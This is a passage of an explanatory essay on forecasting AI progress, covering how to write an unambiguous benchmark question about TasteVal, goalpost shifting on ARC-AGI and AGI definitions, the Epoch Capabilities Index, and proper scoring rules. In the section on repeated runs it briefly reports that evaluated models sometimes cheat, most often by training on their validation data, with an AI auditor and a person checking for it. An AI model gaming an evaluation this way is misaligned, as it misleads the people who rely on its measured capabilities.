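Early April is almost three months before the deadline, but the trend could still miss it. The trend would reach ten in early January with a doubling time of 1.7 months, and in early August with 5.0 months. To meet the deadline, the doubling time can be no longer than about 4.4 months. The fast trend is also based on less than a year of models, and before December 2025 the doubling time was 14 months. New models arrive at irregular intervals, and someone has to test them. A forecaster could defend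 a probability anywhere from about 50% to 85%.

### Attacking the draft

The headline is too broad because TasteVal gives every participant a fixed problem, so it doesn't measure the ability to choose problems worth solving. Similar-sounding tests also give less favorable results. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had models choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, against an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six models propose and rank small experiments, and could not show that the experiments they ranked first were better than the ones they wrote first. The headline should name the test and the measure, because "research skill" would mislead people who read no further.

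"Ten times as good" is worse because it could also refer to TasteVal's second measure, which ignores how much compute a run used and compares only the final results. Opus 5.5 scored 1.14 on that measure, and the doubling time is 14.6 months. At that rate a model would reach ten in the summer of 2030, more than three years later than on the compute multiplier. Two forecasters who agreed about AI could therefore give opposite answers because they had different measures in mind.

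"Publicly available" doesn't cover the case where a public model refuses to do the work. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight problems, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusal as missing data. This hardly mattered, since scoring everyone on the same seven problems gave 2.25. But they left out Fable 5.0 entirely because it refused so often. A model's multiplier can differ enormously between problems, so a model that attempted only its four best might get a very high average. The repaired rules should require a model to attempt at least seven of the eight problems.

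The "standard set-up" is one of several in the same paper. In one variant, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function on four of the problems, and Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems the drop could be chance, but if it is real, it equals slightly more than one doubling, or about three months of progress. In another variant, they stopped Opus 5.0 from idling between experiments until it had generated at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. That raised its multiplier by a factor of about 1.4 and its total cost by 53%. A company that wanted the question to resolve yes could therefore look for a better harness instead of building a better model.

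Replacing the Coder could also inflate the result. The human baseline comes from experts who worked with Opus 4.8, so a model with a newer Coder might beat that baseline partly because its code had fewer bugs. The rules don't need a cap on spending, because an average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, and the limits on chip time and elapsed time already apply to both.

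The draft doesn't specify how to count repeated runs. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times per problem and averaged the results. They also examined keeping only the run, out of several, that scored best on the validation data, and someone could report that kind of figure as a tenfold multiplier. The repaired version has to count every run except those that break the rules. In their method, an AI auditor looks for cheating, most often a model training on its validation data, and a person confirms each case.

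The threshold also doesn't specify whether the central estimate or the lower end of the interval has to reach ten. The lower end of Opus 5.5's interval is half its central estimate. If later intervals are proportionally as wide, a model would need a central estimate of 20 for the lower end to reach ten. That extra doubling would move the projected date from early April to early July, just after the deadline. Using the central estimate is less demanding but keeps the outcome uncertain.

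TasteVal's scale may need to be extended before it can measure a multiplier of ten. Once a model beats the best human score, its multiplier depends only on how quickly it reached that score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Opus 5.0 and convert the result into human units. They trust a reference only when a model's multiplier against it is between 0.05 and 3. A model with a multiplier of ten in human units would probably be above that range for Opus 5.0, so they would have to add a stronger reference. The rules should allow this addition, because the paper describes the procedure, but should exclude any other change to the formula.

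The deadline is ambiguous when a model is released before it but the test result is published after it. In the example that inspired the question, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September and the TasteVal result came out in October. If that happened again around 30 June, people would disagree about which date counts. A better question would require a release by 30 June and allow three more months for the test.

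The most damaging words in the draft are "otherwise the answer is no", because a no should mean that somebody tested the leading models and they fell short. TasteVal comes from two researchers at a small organisation, P-Zero Research, who have kept the problems private to keep them out of training data. Nobody can run the test without their help. If they move on to other work, the question resolves no even if every new model is twenty times as efficient as the experts, and the forecasters who were right about AI get the worst scores. Whoever posts the question could make a test more likely by paying for it. At $282 a run, six runs on each of eight problems would cost about $13,500 per model, plus staff time.

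The fallback lets an author change the standard after seeing results. In June 2027, the author could choose TASTE as the "comparable benchmark" to get a no, or an easier test to get a yes.

### The repaired question

> **Will a released AI model reach a compute multiplier of 10 on TasteVal by 30 June 2027?**
>
> 1. The model must be generally available to the public or to paying customers by the end of 30 June 2027, UTC. The same model must act as the Researcher in every run.
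> 2. The test must use at least seven of the eight problems in the October 2026 paper, with validation scores visible to the Researcher. The human baseline must be calculated on the same problems.
> 3. The Researcher must use the paper's standard scaffold and tools, with Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort as the Coder.
> 4. Each run may use up to 40 H100 hours and 120 hours of elapsed time. Tokens and spending have no separate limit.
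> 5. The testers must make at least six runs per problem and include them all. They may discard individual submissions that break the paper's rules.
> 6. The published central estimate of the compute multiplier must be 10.0 or higher, whatever its error range. The testers may add new references by the paper's method but may not change the formula in any other way.
> 7. P-Zero Research, or an evaluator to which it has given the problems, must publish the result by 30 September 2027. Corrections published by that date count.
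> 8. The answer is no if no model meets the conditions above and the published tests cover at least two of the five released models that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 30 June 2027. If Epoch AI has stopped publishing the index, its last ranking applies.
> 9. If the answer is neither yes nor no under these rules, the question closes without an answer on 1 October 2027.
> 10. Three named people settle disputes by majority, using only these rules and the published record, by 31 October 2027. None of them may work for an AI developer or P-Zero Research, or forecast on this question. Each has a named replacement.

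This version is much longer than the draft, but a forecaster who reads only the headline will still get the main idea right. Under Rule 3, the question will close without an answer if Anthropic withdraws Opus 4.8 before the test, unless P-Zero Research has arranged continued access. A sponsor could also check for that arrangement before posting the question. Because the problems are secret, strangers can agree on what P-Zero Research published but can't verify it.

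A yes would also be easy to overinterpret. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI Researchers' final submissions, and it classified none as having a component new to the literature. A model could reach ten by getting much quicker at tuning and combining known methods, and still not help a laboratory that has run out of known methods to combine.

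## Keeping the standard fixed as AI improves

Goalposts can be shifted in either direction. Suppose a model reaches a multiplier of 10 on TasteVal in June 2027, and someone who had called that a serious warning sign now says the real warning sign is 100. That person has raised the standard. If the best model instead gets stuck at 6 and its developer announces that 5 was the number that mattered all along, the developer has lowered it. But if an auditor finds that the models reached 10 through an error in the scoring code, asking for a different test is reasonable, even though at first glance it looks just like raising the standard.

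The difference is that the error would be there whoever passed or failed, and outsiders can check for it. It also invalidates old results, both passes and failures. A critic who rejects a test after a high score has to stop citing the low scores from the same test, and a company that drops a requirement as meaningless has to stop advertising the models that met it.

### The AI effect

For at least half a century, researchers have complained that once a machine can do something, people stop counting it as intelligence. They call this the AI effect. Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up the complaint by saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. In her history *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck described how critics responded to each success, such as a program that played good checkers, by objecting that it wasn't really thinking.

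The complaint is often fair, but sometimes a machine's success shows that the test was weak. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. By the time IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, he had decided that chess didn't require thought. He had good reason to change his mind, even though the change resembles the AI effect. Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess, as anyone could confirm by giving it another task, so it was a direct counterexample to his original guess.

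The same reply is much weaker against a model that passes a reasoning test and also writes software and proves theorems. It can also turn into a habit of counting only the failures. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a score of 100% would not show that a system is AGI, and compares bad measures of intelligence to measuring happiness by counting smiles. The essay is right that a perfect score would not be proof, but it also cites the GPT models' nearly flat scores on ARC-AGI-2 as evidence about the pace of progress. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on that test in July 2026, and by the same reasoning, that steep rise is evidence of fast progress.

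### ARC-AGI, three times over

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first ARC-AGI in 2019. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that he defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks", or how quickly someone can learn something new. Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to another grid. Since every puzzle has a different rule, memorising old puzzles shouldn't help much.

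In remarks quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet noted that language models' scores on ARC-AGI rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet called this a surprising and important jump, but added in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that passing the test did not amount to AGI and that o3 still failed some very easy tasks.

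Chollet also predicted that o3 might score under 30% on the next version, even at high compute, while a smart person without training would score over 95%. When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, ARC Prize (2025) estimated that o3 would get about 4% at its low setting and perhaps 15–20% with thousands of dollars of computing per task. His prediction about o3 therefore looked right, but his prediction about people is harder to score because the average participant got 60% and he hadn't defined "smart".

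ARC-AGI-2 was designed partly to fix a flaw in the original benchmark. According to its public list of changes, ARC Prize removed every puzzle that entrants had solved in a 2020 contest, because those puzzles were vulnerable to brute force, meaning a search through huge numbers of candidate rules. Anyone could check that flaw, and it was unrelated to o3, although it had been visible for more than four years. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* also lists a wider useful range of scores as a goal, which is an ordinary improvement in measurement.

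It was also partly a harder test. ARC Prize studied where reasoning models failed and designed new puzzles around those weaknesses, such as applying several interacting rules at once. The only problem with the easier puzzles was that AI could now solve them. Choosing tasks this way nearly guarantees a low score at launch, so the drop from 75.7% to 4% doesn't mean that o3 became less capable between December and March.

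The date on which AI solved ARC-AGI-2 depends on who was trying and how much computing power they could use. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* called ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 effectively saturated in March 2026, largely because of software that people had built around the models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June. The prize contest tightly limits each entry's computing power, and its 2025 winner scored only 24%. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the results published in December 2026, and the best reached 91.25%.

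AI systems beat ARC-AGI-3 much faster. On 25 March, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a frontier AI score of 0.26%. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet soon told an interviewer that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in early July, and less than two months later GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% with the more generous harness. ARC Prize didn't treat that score as proof of AGI, in line with its warning in the spring.

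| Version | Launch | What it added | When AI largely solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Learning a rule from a few examples | December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Several interacting rules, and a report of cost | March to December 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Exploring a game and finding its aim | September 2026, with one harness |

ARC Prize has been open about its plan to keep replacing the test. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target". Chollet said in 2024 that the series would end when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, at which point AGI will have arrived. That is a real commitment, but it has no deadline, so the search for one more task could go on forever. ARC Prize could fix this by announcing how many designers will search, and for how long, before it declares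 the gap closed.

It has also published two definitions of AGI that set different standards. The 2025 definition requires that no tasks remain that are easy for humans but hard for AI. The 2026 definition requires a system to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system could meet the first but not the second if it still needed far more practice than a person to learn a skill such as air traffic control.

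The next version will be a good test of whether ARC Prize keeps to its rule. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 should launch in early 2027 and will target an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. ARC Prize will have kept its rule if ordinary people find those tasks easy, but it will have raised its comparison group if the tasks need an unusually inventive person. The human results at launch should show which is the case, as long as they include the average person's score. The 100% listed for humans on ARC-AGI-2 means only that at least two people solved each task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two to ten people attempted each one.

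### OpenAI's definitions

Under OpenAI's 2018 charter, a system counts as AGI only if it is highly autonomous and can outperform people at most of the work that has economic value. By 2023 the company was also using the looser phrase "generally smarter than humans", which leaves out autonomy and work. In 2024 the press reported an internal scale of five levels, from chatbots up to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation, and then a $100 billion profit test in the company's agreement with Microsoft. In February 2025 Sam Altman called AGI a weakly defined term and described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. He said in a footnote that he did not intend to change the definitions in the Microsoft agreement, so the company's public description of AGI then differed from the one in its contract.

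Compared with the charter, Altman's version replaces "outperform" with "human level" and "most" with "many", and omits autonomy. A system could satisfy his version and still fall well short of the charter's. Greg Brockman's remarks at the Astra launch included no threshold.

This looks like lowering the standard to announce success, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI did not withdraw the charter or formally declare AGI, and an executive's loose remark doesn't amend the charter. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term that has no downside now that no contract depends on it. That fits the timing of Brockman's remark, but the 2025 wording was already looser while the Microsoft clause was still in force. OpenAI could end the argument by choosing one measurable definition and publishing the results for each new model.

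A standard fixed in advance can still be too low. The consultancy Forrester had forecast that "competent AGI" would arrive between 2026 and 2030, and after Astra's launch it published *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Forrester had described this stage beforehand, so it didn't change its standard after the launch. The description is fairly demanding in some ways, since the system has to carry out interrelated tasks over days, identify gaps in its own knowledge and refine its actions using memory and self-critique. But it has to do this only within a specific domain and under close supervision, which is hard to reconcile with the word "general".

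### A scale that outlasts its benchmarks

Another way to cope with saturated tests is to put many tests on the same scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Few models have taken all of them, but enough have taken several for Epoch AI to work out which are harder. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

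Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope *a* sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. For a score *p*, the formula is equivalent to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a*(*C* − *D*), which is easier to use by hand.

Epoch AI fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The example below uses invented scores for two models at those points and for a newer model whose capability is unknown.

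| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model at 130 | 50% | 5% |
| Model at 150 | 88% | 27% |
| Newer model | 98% | 73% |

1. On the old benchmark, the model at 130 scores 50%, so the difficulty is 130. The model at 150 scores 88%, and ln(0.88/0.12) is 1.99. Dividing by the 20 points between the models gives a slope of about 0.1.
2. On the new benchmark, the same two models give ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94 and ln(0.27/0.73) = −0.99. The difference is 1.95 over 20 points, so the slope is again about 0.1. The model at 150 is therefore about 10 points below the difficulty, which is about 160.
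3. The newer model scores 73% on the new benchmark, and ln(0.73/0.27) is 0.99. It is about 10 points above the difficulty, at 170.

A still better model at 180 would score 99% on the old benchmark, barely above the previous model's 98%, but 88% on the new one. The old benchmark can no longer separate the two models, but it has already connected the new benchmark to the scale.

The real calculation estimates everything at once and gives a range for each model. It needs middling scores, so Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores are between 10% and 90%. A benchmark on which every model scores below 1%, like ARC-AGI-3 at launch, adds very little. According to *A benchmark is a sensor*, a thousand questions of similar difficulty measure a narrow range precisely, while a thousand of mixed difficulty cover a wide range with more noise.

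The first ARC-AGI is a narrow benchmark in this sense. It has the same estimated difficulty (145.4) as WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. But a model has to improve by only about 13 points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, compared with about 35 on WeirdML.

Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied that record within a week. The best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is about four months of progress. On ARC-AGI-1, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra both score 98.5%. On WeirdML, the formula would predict about 91% for Fable 5.2 and 87% for GPT-6 Astra.

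### What the index can't fix

No point on this scale means general AI. Epoch AI compares the index to Elo ratings in chess, which have no maximum, and says a score is meaningless without other models' scores to compare it with. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds people to the scale, but doing so requires choosing which people and tests to use. That version uses a larger set of benchmarks, leaves out eight that people find easy, and gets different values from Epoch AI's. If people still beat AI on some of those eight benchmarks, omitting them makes AI look closer to human level.

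The size of a point also depends on the model behind the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the test designers' assumptions determine the intervals. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, that would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, close to METR's own estimate for recent models. But the same progress is a straight line on the index and exponential growth in time horizon, so a chart of the index can't show whether AI is accelerating in any sense independent of the scale.

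Developers can tune their models to popular benchmarks, and a very capable specialized model may score low. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* lists fair comparison of scores from different test conditions as an unsolved problem.

For a forecasting question, the most awkward limit is that old values can change. Epoch AI refits the whole scale when new results arrive, and it may revisit the two anchors, so "Will a model reach 185 by the end of 2027?" could change meaning after people have answered. It would be safer to use a ratio, such as a model's lead over GPT-5 divided by GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This ratio is 1.2 for Fable 5.2, which is 24 points above GPT-5, and would be 1.75 for a model that scored 185. Moving or stretching the scale doesn't affect the ratio, but new data still could, so the saved copy of the source should include the list of benchmarks and the public code.

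### Rules for revising an indicator

Nobody can keep one test useful forever, but an author can limit the room for argument when it changes.

1. Freeze the version. Number it, save its tasks, harness and marking rules, and keep testing new models on it after a successor appears. ARC Prize still publishes scores on all three versions, which is how anyone can see that the older bars didn't move.
2. Name the successor in advance, along with the result that will trigger the switch. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) dates the ARC-AGI-3 preview to July 2025, when ARC-AGI-2 was still far from solved. In March 2026 ARC Prize announced yearly releases up to a fifth version, as TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reports. The author should run both versions on the same models until several have middling scores on each, so that others can link them.
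3. Set a ladder of thresholds. With a single finish line, everyone argues about the definition of success at the moment when a company most wants to announce it.
4. Write down what each result would imply, including a bad one.
5. Publish every change with its date, the old wording, the reason, and which results the author had already seen. Label it as a higher bar, a lower bar or a repair.

People are most likely to skip the fourth rule, and ARC-AGI-4 is a good chance to try it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that, by the end of 2029, an AI system will run a research project at a leading laboratory for three months without human direction. Before ARC-AGI-4 launches, the forecaster could publish a table like this one (the numbers here are invented).

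| Best ARC-AGI-4 score by the end of 2027 | Chance of this score | Estimate for the research project afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% to 85% | 30% | 35% |
| Over 85% | 50% | 51% |

The three estimates, weighted by their chances, must average 40%, and they do. The forecaster therefore can't plan to drop to 20% after a low score and stay at 40% after any higher one. If somebody shows that brute-force search can solve ARC-AGI-4, the forecaster may withdraw the table, but only as a whole, including the row for low scores.

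## Scoring the forecasts

When 2027 ends, one row of the ARC-AGI-4 table will have come true, and anyone will be able to score the probability the forecaster gave it. Forecasters mostly use three scoring rules. As written here, a lower score is better on all three.

| Scoring rule | Formula | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (*p* − *o*)² | Yes-or-no questions |
| Logarithmic score | −ln(probability given to what happened) | Questions with two or more possible answers, where a confident mistake should cost a lot |
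| Continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) | ∫ (*F*(*x*) − **1**{*x* ≥ *y*})² d*x* | Numbers and dates |

In the Brier score, *p* is the forecast and *o* is the outcome (1 or 0). In the CRPS, *F*(*x*) is the probability the forecaster gave to a result of *x* or less, and *y* is the actual result. The term **1**{*x* ≥ *y*} is 1 when *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

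Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but states *p*. The score will be (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects a score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast. The term (*p* − *q*)² is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so the forecaster's best strategy is to state *q*. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Brier's 1950 paper as the first attempt to design a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit.

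Simpler rules often fail this test. If the penalty were the distance between the forecast *p* and the outcome *o*, someone who believed an event had a 30% chance would expect a penalty of 0.3 + 0.4*p* and would do best to forecast 0%. Counting how often a forecaster is on the right side of 50% also fails, because forecasts of 51% and 99% earn the same credit.

### The Olympiad gold medal

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts had given it 8.6%.

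| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955 | (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835 |
| Logarithmic score | −ln 0.023 = 3.77 | −ln 0.086 = 2.45 |

The experts did better under both rules, but the two groups' Brier scores are much closer than their logarithmic scores. The Brier score depends on how far a forecast was from 100%, and both groups were more than 90 points away. Because the score can't go above 1, there is little room left to separate them. The gap between the logarithmic scores depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. The experts' probability was 3.7 times the superforecasters', so the gap is ln 3.7, or 1.3. If the superforecasters had said 0.023%, their Brier score would have risen only to 0.9995, but their logarithmic score would have more than doubled to 8.38, and at 0% it would have been infinite.

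The medal is weaker evidence about the two groups than either gap suggests. Suppose the superforecasters keep giving 2.3% to other long shots, and the experts keep giving 8.6%. Each time one of these events fails to happen, the superforecasters gain 0.0069 on the experts in Brier score, so 18 failures would more than cancel the effect of the medal. Under the logarithmic rule it would take 20. The medal therefore counts for nearly the same under both rules, even though the scores look so different. Someone who thought beforehand that one of the two probabilities was right, but had no idea which, should now give the experts' number a 79% chance of being right. That is real evidence, but it's far from conclusive. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 different questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones.

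The Brier score gives little reward for skill at forecasting rare events, which matters a lot for questions about danger. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50% on the rest averages 0.125. Another, who has no special knowledge of the rare events but cuts the average on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15, gets a better score of about 0.10.

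The logarithmic score handles rare events better, and its total over many questions has a natural meaning. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that if the questions are independent, adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the forecaster who gave the highest probability to the full set of outcomes gets the best total. But one wrongly resolved question can ruin a confident forecaster's total. If a site resolves 2% of its questions wrongly, someone who is 99.9% sure that an event won't happen should still put the probability of a yes at about 2%. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting both scores, along with calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies.

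### Forecasts of a number

The CRPS is the Brier score for every possible threshold, added together. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to 185 and 195 as the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the end of 2027, and the record turns out to be 195. For every threshold between those numbers, the forecaster gave a 50% chance that the record would be below it, but the record was above it. The squared error is 0.25 at each threshold across a ten-point range, so the CRPS is 2.5. A prediction of 185 alone would have scored 10, because the CRPS of a single-number forecast is the size of the miss.

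The CRPS gives credit for near misses, which is usually sensible, but it can give a forecast a better score for an outcome the forecaster ruled out than for one they expected. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to a modest improvement, to between 179 and 181, and a breakthrough, to between 199 and 201, and rules out anything in between. The forecast would score 5.08 (lower is better) if the record were 180, but 4.83 if it were 190. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) objects to the CRPS for this reason and recommends always reporting the logarithmic score as well, which would be infinite for 190.

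Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two strictly proper scoring rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Tournament organizers should therefore choose the rule before the results come in, for the same reason that a question writer fixes the threshold in advance.

### Beating a baseline

A Brier score of 0.20 means little until we know how hard the questions were. The usual solution is to score a baseline forecast on the same questions and calculate

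skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score).

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative skill is worse than the baseline. The two most useful baselines are "no change", which predicts that the latest value will persist, and "trend continuation", which extends the recent rate of change.

The index record was 174 in November 2026 and had been rising 14 points a year, so for the end of 2027 no change predicts 174 and the trend predicts about 190. If someone predicts 188 and the record turns out to be 195, the errors are 7 for the forecaster, 21 for no change and 5 for the trend. The forecaster's skill is 67% against no change but −40% against the trend. A ruler would have done better. (For yes-or-no questions, a baseline also has to be a probability. No change might become a 3% chance of crossing a distant threshold, based on how often such jumps happened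 in the past.)

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat either baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute says this is because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

Published track records often use much weaker baselines. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* reports a Brier score of 0.207 for the site's community on yes-or-no AI questions, against 0.25 for saying 50% every time. That is a skill of 17%, but 50% is easy to beat because most AI milestones with a deadline don't happen in time. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) covers 41 such questions, of which 11 (27%) resolved yes. The community scored 0.203, slightly worse than the 0.196 it would have scored by saying 27% on every question. Nobody knew the 27% in advance, but a forecaster who had looked at earlier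 questions could have started well below 50%.

For questions about numbers, Metaculus has compared forecasts with a uniform distribution over the range the question allows. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found that about 70% of the site's predictions in a tournament on AI progress beat this baseline. Their average advantage in logarithmic score was 0.70. But the question writer chooses the range, and doubling it would add 0.69 in natural logarithms, or 1 in base 2, to everyone's advantage even if their forecasts stayed the same.

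Forecasters who choose their own questions can score well by choosing easy ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes a correction that estimates each question's difficulty and adjusts the Brier scores so that forecasters who answered different questions can be compared.

### When will it happen?

Suppose Ann and Ben forecast when an AI system will first run a research project at a leading laboratory for three months without human direction.

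| Chance that it happens by the end of | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40% | 10% |
| 2028 | 60% | 25% |
| 2029 | 75% | 45% |

Scoring can start before the event happens because each row is a yes-or-no question with its own deadline. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2028, Ann's Brier scores add up to 0.40² + 0.60² = 0.52 and Ben's to 0.10² + 0.25² = 0.07. If it happens during 2028, Ann's total is 0.40² + 0.40² = 0.32 and Ben's is 0.10² + 0.75² = 0.57.

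This total is a CRPS in yearly steps, cut off at the present. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) explains that the cut-off version still rewards honest forecasts for the period it covers. It works for full distributions, and a related score works for medians and other percentiles, but the paper shows that no such score exists for an average date. A survey should therefore ask for percentiles. The Metaculus dates for weakly general AI can already be scored this way. The 2023 median was January 2026, which implied an even chance by then and gives a penalty of 0.25 at that deadline.

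*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, 2026) extends the approach to cases where observation stops at a random time, which could help when a question's source disappears.

Scoring only the questions that have resolved favours people who predicted early dates. Suppose Ann and Ben give the same forecasts as above for each of 100 milestones like this one, and Ben is exactly right about the first year, so ten of them happen in 2027. Ann looks much better on those ten, scoring 0.36 to Ben's 0.81, but Ben does better on all 100, averaging 0.09 to Ann's 0.18.

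Taggart and colleagues showed the same reversal with 10,000 simulated product failures. One simulated forecaster knew the correct probabilities, and another had the same information but systematically predicted failures too early. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. On those products alone, the too-early forecaster had the better CRPS, 0.237 against 0.315. The accurate forecaster did better, 0.232 against 0.275, on a score that covered all the products up to six months.

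The effect also appears in real data. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, examined 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions, 35 of which had resolved early and had scheduled dates still in the future. Including those 35 raised the apparent frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. Lehmann's remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if its answer is already known.

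For AI, scoring only the resolved questions can reverse the conclusion. Of the 41 date questions that Dillon examined, seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the forecasts suggested. Taken alone, those seven look like strong evidence that AI progressed faster than expected. But forecasters had given five of the 41 at least a 75% chance of resolving by then, and only two of those five had. Across all the questions, forecasters had if anything expected progress too soon, though the numbers are tiny and one of the three that had not resolved perhaps should have.

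Payment can push forecasts in the same direction. If a site pays as soon as an event happens, an early event brings an early reward. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, calculate the best answer for a forecaster who values early payment more. With a total probability *q*, of which *e* is the chance that the event happens early, and early money worth 1 + *r* times as much, it is

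(*q* + *er*) ÷ (1 + *er*).

If forecasters are paid as soon as the answer is known, someone who believes an event has a 30% chance of happening by the deadline, including 20% in the first year, and who values money 10% more if it comes a year sooner, should report 31.4%. With a 50% premium, they should report 36.4%. Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence in tournament data that forecasters respond to this incentive. Paying for each yearly deadline on its own date, even if the answer is already known, would remove the incentive, but it would require forecasters to care today about a payment in 2035.

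### Ten benchmarks, one and a half tests

Forecasts of ten benchmark scores for the same year can succeed or fail together, so they shouldn't be counted as ten separate tests of the forecaster. Suppose there is an even chance that a new training method works. If it does, each of ten benchmarks has a 90% chance of crossing its threshold, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. An honest forecaster says 50% for all ten and gets an average Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler who says 90% for all ten expects to average 0.09 if the method works and 0.73 if it doesn't. The gambler's expected score is therefore 0.41, much worse than the honest forecaster's, but if the method works, the gambler will probably finish far ahead.

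In a large tournament, some people will gamble on each outcome, so one of these gamblers is likely to win whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted structuring the answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer.

A standard formula estimates how many independent questions a correlated set is equivalent to. For *n* questions with an average correlation of *ρ*, the estimate is *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). In this example the correlation is 0.64, so ten benchmarks are equivalent to 10 ÷ 6.76, or about one and a half independent questions. If the correlation were 0.3, they would be equivalent to 2.7. Real AI benchmarks are probably closer to the first case, since a single capability index can summarise dozens of them fairly well.

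A tournament can reduce the problem by grouping questions that depend on the same development and giving each group equal weight in the final average. It can also repeat the exercise in different years, so that one lucky bet doesn't decide the result. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well AI models forecast, also includes questions about pairs of events. In the example, the chance that two benchmarks both cross their thresholds is 41%. A forecaster who says 25% has the right probability for each benchmark but has missed the correlation between them.

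### When nobody can wait for the answer

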